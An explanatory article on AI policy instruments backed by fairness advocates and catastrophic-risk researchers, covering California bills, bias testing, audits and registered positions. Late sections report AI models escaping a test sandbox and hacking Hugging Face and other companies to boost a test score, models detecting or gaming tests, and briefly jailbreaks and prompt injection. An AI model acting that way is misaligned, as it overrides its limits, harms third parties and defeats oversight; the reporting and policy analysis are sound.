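# AI policy instruments backed by both fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers

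## The two groups, the policy instruments and the documents that record positions

AI policy consists of the laws and proposals through which governments try to control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Two groups outside the industry have pressed for such laws, for different reasons. Fairness advocates are civil rights, consumer, labour and digital rights groups, and scholars of algorithmic fairness. Their main concern is harm that AI does to people now, for example when software that screens job applicants rejects one racial group more often than another. Catastrophic-risk researchers are individuals and organisations mainly concerned about AI causing mass death, vast damage or loss of human control.

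The two groups have argued in public over which of these problems deserves attention, but they have also backed some of the same bills. Whether they agree depends a good deal on the policy instrument, which is the specific legal mechanism, such as a duty to report accidents, rather than the goal it serves. Two organisations can share a goal such as accountability but want quite different laws, or support the same law for unrelated reasons.

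### The organisations

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 American organisations, is clearly a fairness advocate. In a July letter to a commission of House Democrats, it asked for mandatory bias testing and a statute on disparate impact, the doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Other fairness advocates include the service workers' union SEIU California, the local campaign group Oakland Privacy and TechEquity, which campaigns for technology to benefit everyone equitably. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also belongs in this group, though less clearly, since it works on civil liberties online.

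The Future of Life Institute is perhaps the best known of the catastrophic-risk organisations. In an open letter published in March 2023, it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety later published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative are smaller organisations with the same main concern.

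Bridging organisations, such as Encode AI (2025), also known as Encode and Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, work on both sets of concerns and recruit signatories from both groups. With the Secure AI Project, these two organisations sponsored SB 53, a 2025 California law that imposes disclosure requirements on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help its author draft and promote it. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) gave equal prominence to the safety rules and to wider public access to computing power, which the law also promotes.

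Many organisations fit none of these descriptions. For example, the AI developer Anthropic, several parents' groups and the University of California all supported SB 53.

Academics in AI safety and AI ethics mostly co-author within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers used vocabulary from both fields across their work. The two fields therefore seem to overlap more in subject matter than in co-authorship. Conference papers are only an indirect guide to how organisations lobby.

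### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers on AI have often described the split as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that this pair of words runs together four separate choices:

- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further in the future
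- certainty: whether to work on well-understood problems or on speculative ones
- extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a position on one does not determine the position on the others. For example, the injustice that present-day algorithms cause could become lasting, even irreversible inequality, a long-term impact of a near-term capability. People who divide problems into near-term and long-term tend to miss such cases.

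Prunkl and Whittlestone also placed research centres on a chart of capabilities against impacts. They put the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, would usually be called a "long-term" body, and it did concentrate on long-term impacts, but its work covered the whole range of capabilities, including those of existing systems.

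The labels also don't indicate why someone holds a priority. One person may work on discrimination because she thinks the worst off should be helped first, and another because he thinks advanced AI is decades away. They will seem to share a view as long as AI advances slowly, but fast progress would give only him a reason to change his mind.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argued that the labels for the two groups are inaccurate. They said "near term" doesn't fit bias and discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and that systems that escape control may do serious harm within a decade, too soon to be called "long term". They also objected to "ethics" and "safety", since concern for future people is an ethical view and a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people the police use it on. They counted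 many more than two camps, including open-source developers, security professionals and libertarians.

Naming each group after the harm it fears avoids most of these problems, but not all. The definition of fairness advocates still refers to time, because it includes the word "now", and EFF's worries about government access to records would fit a third heading better than either of the two.

### The instruments

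Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public authority when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Under SB 53 a developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition of an incident determines which harms must be reported, and SB 53's definition covers harms including deaths from loss of control of a model, but not a wrongful refusal of a loan.

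An independent audit is an examination of an AI system or its developer by a body that the developer does not control. An auditor may test the system itself or only check whether the company has followed its own written procedures. SB 1047 preceded SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor starting in 2028.

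Liability rules determine who pays after harm has happened. Under a negligence rule, the injured person must show that the defendant was careless, while under strict liability the defendant pays even if it was careful. A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute themselves, without waiting for a public authority to act.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step, and both California bills set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis of SB 1047 quoted the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, as justifying such a threshold on the grounds that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computation used to train them. The threshold only determines which developers are subject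 to the duties set out elsewhere in the bills.

A licence is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before it trains, releases or sells a system. Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, by contrast, a developer may release a model without anyone's approval once it has published its safety framework and a report on the model.

An impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system may affect people, usually done before the system is used. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) recommended a version of this, with equity assessments during design and tests for unequal results before and after release. A California bill, AB 2930, would have required companies to show that their automated decision tools do not discriminate. Consumer Watchdog noted that amendments narrowed the bill to employment, removing health care, housing and financial services.

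Legislators usually combine several instruments in one bill. SB 53 contains a compute threshold, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, so an organisation's support for the bill is weak evidence of its position on any one of them.

### Registered positions

A registered position is support or opposition that an organisation files with a legislature. In California, the staff of most committees list these positions at the end of their analysis of a bill. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed 56 entries in support of SB 53 in its analysis of 11 September. They include the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research as well as TechEquity Action, SEIU California and Oakland Privacy, which shows that organisations from both groups backed the bill. The number of entries is a less reliable guide to how many organisations did so, because Encode accounts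 for three of the 56, under three versions of its name.

Bills also change after groups register their positions. Amendments had by then removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. A group that supported the bill when it required audits could therefore still be listed as supporting it without them. Under the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), staff assume that an old letter still holds until the organisation sends a new one.

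The heading under which a committee lists an organization can mislead readers about its position. On 26 March 2024 EFF (2024) sent a letter on SB 1047 with the position "support if amended". It wanted the bill refocused on a public computing cluster, which would in effect have removed the bill's central safety duties. In June the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed EFF under "Support If Amended", consistent with its letter. After the session EFF (2024) wrote that it had opposed the bill, and it counted the bill's defeat among its victories. Under the Senate privacy committee's 2026 policy, EFF would not have been listed at all, because that committee leaves out "support if amended" positions and counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition.

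A group's absence from a list of positions is even weaker evidence. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee includes a letter in its analysis only if it receives the letter at least a week before the hearing, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) does not list positions in its analyses. In 2025, before the Senate had passed SB 53, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported that it had received "no timely opposition" to the bill, which does not rule out opposition that arrived late. By September, nine business groups were on record against the bill, four of them "unless amended", but the text had changed. The version before the Senate committee dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and according to Encode AI, Senator Wiener did not announce the amendments that expanded it until July.

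An organisation gives its reasons in its letter, but the letters are hard to get. CalMatters (2026) reported in March that they are public records, but the California legislature does not post them online, so anyone who wants one has to ask for it. Most readers therefore rely on the summary by committee staff, and Jerry Hill, a former state senator, told CalMatters that some committee consultants slanted their summaries. Two bills to put the letters online missed a legislative deadline without a hearing, according to California Insider's *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*.

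### Consultation submissions

In a consultation, a government department publishes questions and anybody may answer. Submissions are the best evidence on design, since an organisation can explain in its own words who should carry out an audit or which incidents a company should report, but they cannot provide a fair sample of opinion. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, identified who had answered consultations in three countries. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked in early 2024 about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and received 326 comments. Australia's industry department asked in mid-2023 about responsible AI in general, received 510 submissions and published 447 of them.

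| Respondents | United States, 2024 | Australia, 2023 (published only) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) |
| Firms | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) |
| Universities, think tanks and research groups | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) |
| Trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) |
| Government bodies | 0 | 5 (1%) |
| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) |
| Total | 326 | 447 |

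Seventeen American non-profits are a small sample for judging the views of two movements, and some may belong to neither. Aaronson and Moreno sorted respondents by how they described themselves, so a catastrophic-risk organisation that calls itself a research institute is in a different category from a civil rights charity. Colombia allowed little more than a week for replies, and 73 people responded. According to the breakdown, three of the responses came from civil society organisations.

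The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. A group that skipped a question on liability, for example, may have had no view, no expertise or no time. In Australia, 63 submissions stayed confidential and the government did not say who attended its round tables, so an organisation with no published submission may still have taken part.

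### Coalition letters

The Tech Oversight Project (2026) led a coalition letter in May against preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, as well as Equal Rights Advocates, the American Association of People with Disabilities and the American Federation of Teachers. The letter is good evidence that they share a position on preemption, but it does not show which state laws they would most like to save.

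Letters sometimes mention other instruments in passing, and these mentions are weak evidence of support. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), a June letter from more than 130 groups, listed a federal AI centre's power to make rules on audits among the "important proposals" in a draft federal bill. The groups signed to stop preemption and may not all support federal audit rules.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and few said they agreed with all or even most of the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents did share unease about the speed of development and a wish to make regulators, companies and the public take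 notice. This was a student project with a small, self-selected sample, and it studied individuals, who can sign on impulse in a way that an organisation with a board and a policy team perhaps cannot. Still, the findings are a reason not to infer motives or priorities from a list of signatories.

Organisations that disagree sharply about how to design a policy instrument can also sign the same short letter. The Center for AI Safety's statement is 22 words long and proposes no policy instrument. The Leadership Conference asked for "strong enforcement and remedies", which could mean fines by an agency, lawsuits by a state attorney general or a private right of action.

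### Five degrees of agreement

With these limits in mind, the positions of the two groups on any one instrument fall into five classes.

1. Joint endorsement: organisations from both groups sign the same document or register support for the same bill, as they did with SB 53.
2. Parallel endorsement: both groups ask for the same instrument in separate documents, often with differences of detail.
3. Agreement in name with different designs: both groups use the same word for different things. The Leadership Conference wants testing that would reveal bias, while the supporters of SB 1047 wanted testing that would reveal whether a model could help someone to cause mass casualties.
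4. Support from one side only: one group asks for the instrument and no organisation in the other has a recorded position.
5. Open opposition: an organisation in one group has objected in writing to something that the other group backs. EFF's stand on SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored, is an example.

The hardest distinction is between parallel endorsement and agreement in name. A workable test is whether one statute could give both groups most of what they asked for. A single office might take reports of both discrimination and near-disasters if legislators defined "incident" broadly enough. But a test for biased hiring will not detect a model's skill with pathogens, however broadly the law is written. If a group has taken no position on an instrument, that instrument always goes in the fourth class, never the fifth. A joint endorsement of a whole bill is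 weaker evidence of support for any one of its instruments than a letter in which both groups ask for that instrument by name.

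## What fairness advocates ask for and why

Fairness advocates argue mainly from harm that AI has already done. In testimony to Congress, the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) said such harms "are no longer speculative" and mentioned automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud. The strength of this argument for new laws depends on how good the evidence is, who suffers the harm and who could have prevented it.

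### Harm in hiring, housing and public services

The most precise measurements come from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million job applications that the software company pymetrics had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as their willingness to take risks, and the software then either recommended them for the position or did not. Employers were unlikely to further consider applicants it did not recommend.

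Under American guidelines, a hiring procedure attracts scrutiny if it selects members of one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, and if the gap is too large to be due to chance. Across all applications, pymetrics passed this test. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of the applications from Black applicants. They failed even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model and the games contained no explicit information about race.

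Only 40% of the applicants gave their race. Failing the four-fifths test for a position also doesn't necessarily violate the law, because the employer may be able to justify its procedure. The results still support testing each use of a system, since the vendor's average can look fine while particular jobs fail.

Many employers buy from the same vendor, so similar software may screen an applicant repeatedly. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) counters that, for a given number of jobs and applicants, shared software leaves as many people without work as varied software would, though probably different people. This is a good answer to the claim that shared software shuts more people out overall, but it doesn't address the racial gap, which concerns who is shut out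 rather than how many.

A court case shows how the harm comes about in housing. *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for the Leadership Conference (Bains 2026), describes how Mary Louis, a Black woman who had paid her rent without fail for 16 years, was turned down by an automated check from the tenant-screening company SafeRent. SafeRent's formula did not account for her housing voucher, even though housing authorities pay about 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of vouchers, so the omission hurt them most. Newer systems may have similar problems. Common Cause and eight other groups (2026) cite research in which leading language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas with fewer economic opportunities.

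For public benefits and policing, advocates tend to offer examples and mechanisms instead of rates. In its July *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), the Leadership Conference said that AI systems had wrongly ended benefits for people with disabilities. It also described a feedback loop in "predictive policing" in which software sends officers to an area, the officers record more crime because they are there, and the software sends more officers based on the new records. The mechanism is convincing, but it does not show how often the loop occurs or how many people police stop as a result.

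### Notice, explanation and appeal

Consumer Reports (2025) says in *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* that people often don't know what information a system has used about them, and may have no recourse if it is wrong. TheGrio (2025), in *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans*, reported an example from Representative Summer Lee. A single mother with steady work applies for a home and an algorithm turns her down, leaving her with no landlord to talk to and nobody who can explain why. Lee said this burden falls too often on Black and Brown communities, immigrants and poor people. Someone with more money could hire a lawyer or rent elsewhere.

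Advocates want companies and public agencies to tell people when an AI system helped make a decision about them, explain the decision and let them appeal. The ACLU's *Your Questions Answered* emphasised disclosure, because banks, employers and benefits agencies may use AI without telling applicants.

These rights help correct individual mistakes, but they are a poor way to find discrimination, because an applicant who knows why she failed still can't see whether thousands of similar people failed too. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gave a related reason for prevention when it defended the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill before Congress. It said that people often don't know a system has harmed them until it is too late.

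### Disparate impact and the enforcement of civil rights law

Disparate impact is the legal idea behind most proposals for bias testing. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements had nothing to do with the work and excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and the court ruled them unlawful whatever the company had intended. Courts now usually follow three steps, as Bains explained:

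1. The person suing shows with statistics that a practice disproportionately harms a group that the law protects.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice serves a legitimate need, such as picking people who can do the job.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

This suits software well, because few developers set out to discriminate and outsiders can rarely inspect a model. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed a claim that the software company Workday had intentionally discriminated against a job applicant, Derek Mobley, but let his disparate impact claims go ahead. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. The third step gives developers a reason to look for alternatives before anyone sues. According to Bains, developers can almost always build several equally accurate models, and some will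 treat groups more equally than others.

Fairness advocates often ask for enforcement of existing civil rights law. In comments to the White House science office, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejected the idea that such laws hinder AI. But the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact enforcement. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact liability as far as possible, and the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules that December. The Education Department repealed its rules in July 2026, which 60 organisations condemned in *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). The Leadership Conference asked in July for a disparate impact statute that would cover both the developers of AI systems and the companies and agencies that use them.

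Besides bias testing, the July letter asked for independent audits, a private right to sue, and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Its signatories included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the racial justice group Color Of Change, and the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. On 1 December 2026, eight civil rights groups sent Democratic leaders in Congress a letter repeating the requests for audits and a right to sue, as Henderson (2026) reported in *Civil Rights Agenda*.

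An impact assessment covers more than a statistical test because it can also address whether an organisation should use the system at all. EPIC's *Assessing the Assessments* (2025), which deals with state privacy rules, aimed to make such assessments "genuine instruments of accountability". Advocates worry that organisations will assess themselves generously. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that much of AI governance still depends on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

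### Duties for developers and deployers

An AI system that is harmless in one setting can cause harm in another. A hiring model trained on one company's staff may work badly at a company in a different industry. For this reason, *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026) includes advice from Charlotte Burrows, a former head of the federal employment discrimination agency, that employers should evaluate tools on their own data and keep monitoring them after deployment.

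But deployers can't fix everything. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act applied its main duties to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, so those duties mostly wouldn't have covered developers of general-purpose models, which have no fixed use. A later draft from the member states gave these developers some duties but excused any developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to suspect misuse.

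In April 2023 the AI Now Institute led a group of experts who objected to both versions. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), Kak, Myers West and colleagues argued that a developer should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Developers choose the training data and the design. The companies that build on their models usually can't inspect either, and many have less money for testing. If only those companies were liable, a developer could profit from a harmful product without paying for the harm.

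Kak, Myers West and colleagues said that deployers should also answer for the context in which they use a model. They wanted regulation from data collection through to use, and warned against narrow benchmarks that would turn evaluation into a box-ticking exercise. Their examples of harm were hate speech, leaked personal information and unequal access to services, but the argument for regulating developers would apply equally to a developer whose model helped someone make a weapon.

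### Bans and corporate power

Testing makes most sense if a fair version of the system is possible and worth having. Otherwise, a ban may be better. The AI Civil Rights Act would prohibit AI tools that discriminate, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025). Because this bans a result, a company could comply by fixing its software. A ban on predictive policing would be stricter, since it would apply even to software that passed every test. In its July letter, the Leadership Conference cited predictive policing as an example of bias but did not ask Congress to ban it.

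The AI Now Institute focuses more on the size and influence of AI companies. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argued that the public can't hold the industry to account without confronting the power of its largest firms. The institute wanted stronger antitrust enforcement and more power for workers, as well as regulation. Concentration matters for fairness partly because a flaw in a widely used model can affect applicants at many employers at once, and partly because a very large company can lobby against the rules meant to control it.

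### The objection to putting catastrophe first

Many fairness advocates also object to policy that starts from the risk of catastrophe. Davies and Birtwistle (2023) wrote *Seizing the 'AI moment'* for the Ada Lovelace Institute before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They argued that defining "safety" mainly by extreme risks would leave all existing AI systems out of international governance. They wanted the word to cover discrimination, poor working conditions in the supply chain and concentrated economic power, and said that people's view of which harms are significant depends on who they are.

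AI companies' policies give this objection some support. Silva and Oduro (2026) noted in *Whose Safety?* that frontier safety frameworks, which set out when a dangerous capability requires new safeguards, focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no equivalent trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

Silva and Oduro also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Papers on safety rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on ethics, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single label and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly have counted as safety. The growth in safety research also doesn't show that it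 took money or attention from anything else.

Critics also say that talk of catastrophe flatters developers by implying that their products are very powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Companies may well benefit from the story, but that doesn't make it false. Davies and Birtwistle's description of extreme risks as "speculative" is also dated. EPIC's July 2026 *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* cited OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked a digital library as a reason for guardrails.

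Silva and Oduro quoted Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. A reply closer to fairness advocates' own values is that a serious catastrophe would probably hurt vulnerable people most. People without savings or good health care would have the least protection in a long power outage or a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI. This argument is plausible for disasters that many people survive, but not for extinction, which would kill everyone. It also doesn't show that such disasters are likely, which many critics dispute.

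Some dangers fit both the fairness and the catastrophic-risk accounts of AI harm. In *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, the organiser Kelly Hayes (2026) discussed a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who accepted an AI tool's false conclusion that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons material. The United States launched planes and came close to military action. Hayes stressed that people had believed a wrong answer, much as landlords believed SafeRent's scores, and that no machine had "gone rogue".

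In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) proposed to end the argument about the word "safety" by counting any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research. They would then judge each project, whether on bias or terrorism, on its merits. A broader definition would bring more people into the discussion, but legislators would still have to decide how much to spend on each problem.

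### Disagreements among fairness advocates

Fairness advocates differ on how seriously to take catastrophic risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the attention superintelligence receives. EPIC listed national security threats alongside employment discrimination and wrote approvingly of SB 53. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more sceptical in November 2026. She distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended established risk assessment methods.

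Fairness advocates also disagree about how far regulation can work with the industry. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference introduced *Our Tech, Our Future* by telling technology companies that civil rights are "a catalyst for growth". In *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that government policy would fail unless people built power from below.

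The difference matters when a system perhaps should not exist at all. A law that lets police use predictive software after a bias audit also gives that use official approval, so someone who wants the software gone may prefer no audit rule to a weak one. Silva and Oduro come fairly close to this view, since they think checking for discrimination is necessary but not enough, and that many attempts to fix bias have been ineffective. Kak's position is less radical than it may sound, since she helped lead the 2023 brief, which asked for stricter rules on developers. Her doubts seem to be about what regulation can achieve on its own.

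## What catastrophic-risk researchers ask for and why

Catastrophic-risk researchers base their case mainly on harm that nobody could put right. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, and no company has enough money to pay for a pandemic, whereas a tenant-screening company can correct a faulty formula and pay the people it wronged. These researchers therefore want rules that apply before any harm occurs, and often before a company releases a model.

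*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out this reasoning in detail. It proposes regulating development only for models that could do harm so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient", meaning remedies that come after the event. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they did not all endorse every claim. The harms that concern fairness advocates differ partly in scale, since a wrongful cut to someone's disability benefits can also do damage that money doesn't repair.

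A second argument is that AI develops faster than law. In May 2024 a group of US senators published a roadmap for AI policy that left committees to work out the legislation. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) warned that this legislation could come too late, and cited social media as a technology that became hard to regulate once everyone depended on it. The institute listed failures of critical infrastructure and "systematic discrimination against disadvantaged communities" among the likely results of delay.

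### Three problems and the rules that follow from them

Anderljung and colleagues first noted that it is hard to know what a model can do. Average performance may be predictable, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. Some researchers dispute this. Nobody can test a model on every task, and users often find new abilities after release. For example, they discovered that language models do better on hard problems when told to reason step by step. Customers can also add abilities by training a model further or connecting it to other software.

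Misuse is also hard to prevent after release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant reads. The developer often can't see the context that makes a request harmful. For example, a company and a propagandist may both ask for persuasive text.

Dangerous abilities can spread quickly because running a model costs far less than training one. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the trained parameters of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites.

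For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues thought that rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing, would leave some of the worst risks unaddressed. A regulator can inspect a police force, but it can't easily inspect a criminal who has a copy of the model. Thieves may also steal a model before its release, and its developer may already be using it internally. Duties therefore had to begin during development. They proposed three kinds of rules:

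- standards: developers would test a model during and straight after training for dangerous abilities, and for whether it reliably does what people intend. Outside experts would examine it too, and developers would repeat a lighter assessment every few months after release.
- visibility: regulators would learn what developers are doing through disclosure, audits, accident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Without this information they might regulate the wrong things.
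- compliance: a public authority would penalise developers that broke the standards, and might require licences for the riskiest models.

A developer's options for releasing a model would depend on the test results. A chatbot that could answer only school-level questions about biology would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that could help invent vaccines, but also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards. If an assistant could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the assistant and should consider deleting it.

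This scheme depends on powerful models remaining expensive to train. If millions of people could afford to train one, rules for a handful of developers would miss most of the risk. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this. They also worried that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies and that industry experts could shape the rules to favour their employers, which is similar to the AI Now Institute's complaint about corporate power. They did not think any general-purpose model in 2023 had sufficiently dangerous abilities, so their case rested on forecasts.

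### What the organisations have asked for since

The Future of Life Institute asked for more in its 2024 recommendations. Before releasing a very advanced general-purpose system, a developer would have to show that the system was safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. Government auditors or government-accredited private auditors could block the release. A system would fall under the rules if it met any one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP of training computation or 100 billion parameters, so a developer could not avoid the rules by staying below just one threshold. The institute also wanted a central federal AI authority, whistleblower protection that covered contractors, strict liability for the most advanced systems, and a ban on training models on the most dangerous dual-use research.

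Some items on the list had little to do with catastrophe. The institute wanted developers to be held responsible for harm from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, and it welcomed the senators' proposal to ban AI for social scoring. It thought that rules for particular uses might suit most AI systems, but not general-purpose ones. Kak, Myers West and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion in 2023 out of concern about discrimination and privacy.

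In 2025 some requests became more modest and others more drastic. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 53, which requires neither a licence nor an audit. It also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass human abilities. Hundreds of scientists, politicians and others had signed the statement when it appeared on 22 October, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The institute wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support.

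The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wants governments to halt development. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible futures and finds the risk unacceptable in all but one, in which governments build an "off switch" for dangerous AI development and then halt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. The treaty, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, would mainly limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research.

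MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. This number is a personal judgement that others can't check, but it helps explain why MIRI doesn't think disclosure would be enough.

### How the incidents of 2026 changed the evidence

At the start of 2026, the evidence for loss of control still came largely from laboratory tests and forecasts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, described the resulting "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing before release had also become less reliable, because models more often detected tests or exploited loopholes in them. The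 report made no policy recommendations and, unlike the first edition, left out bias and privacy. Davies and Birtwistle had objected to this kind of narrowing in 2023.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate. Their 91-page report examined how a large group of AI agents had coordinated the attack, according to Platformer. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

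The Hugging Face attack fits the case for regulating development unusually well, because at least one of the models was unreleased and a rule that began at release would not have covered it. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models but did not foresee how they would get out. The attack also made the spread of such abilities look more urgent. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote that the best open-weight models were only three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack, and that users can sometimes remove the open-weight models' safeguards.

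Catastrophic-risk organisations soon cited the incidents in their requests. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* presented the attack as a case of the law failing to keep up with AI and included a call for a verifiable pause in development. The same issue reported the institute's latest safety grades for nine AI companies. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which concerns how well they are prepared to prevent catastrophe, and even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. In a later update, MIRI cited "a series of rogue AI incidents" and argued that people may soon be unable to switch off AI agents.

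Some of the evidence now also comes from people inside the companies. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down automated AI development. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A company seems unlikely to advertise itself by admitting that it can't control its products.

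### What critics still dispute

Some critics still call these risks speculative. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that a proposed federal ban would penalize existing AI for what future AI might do.

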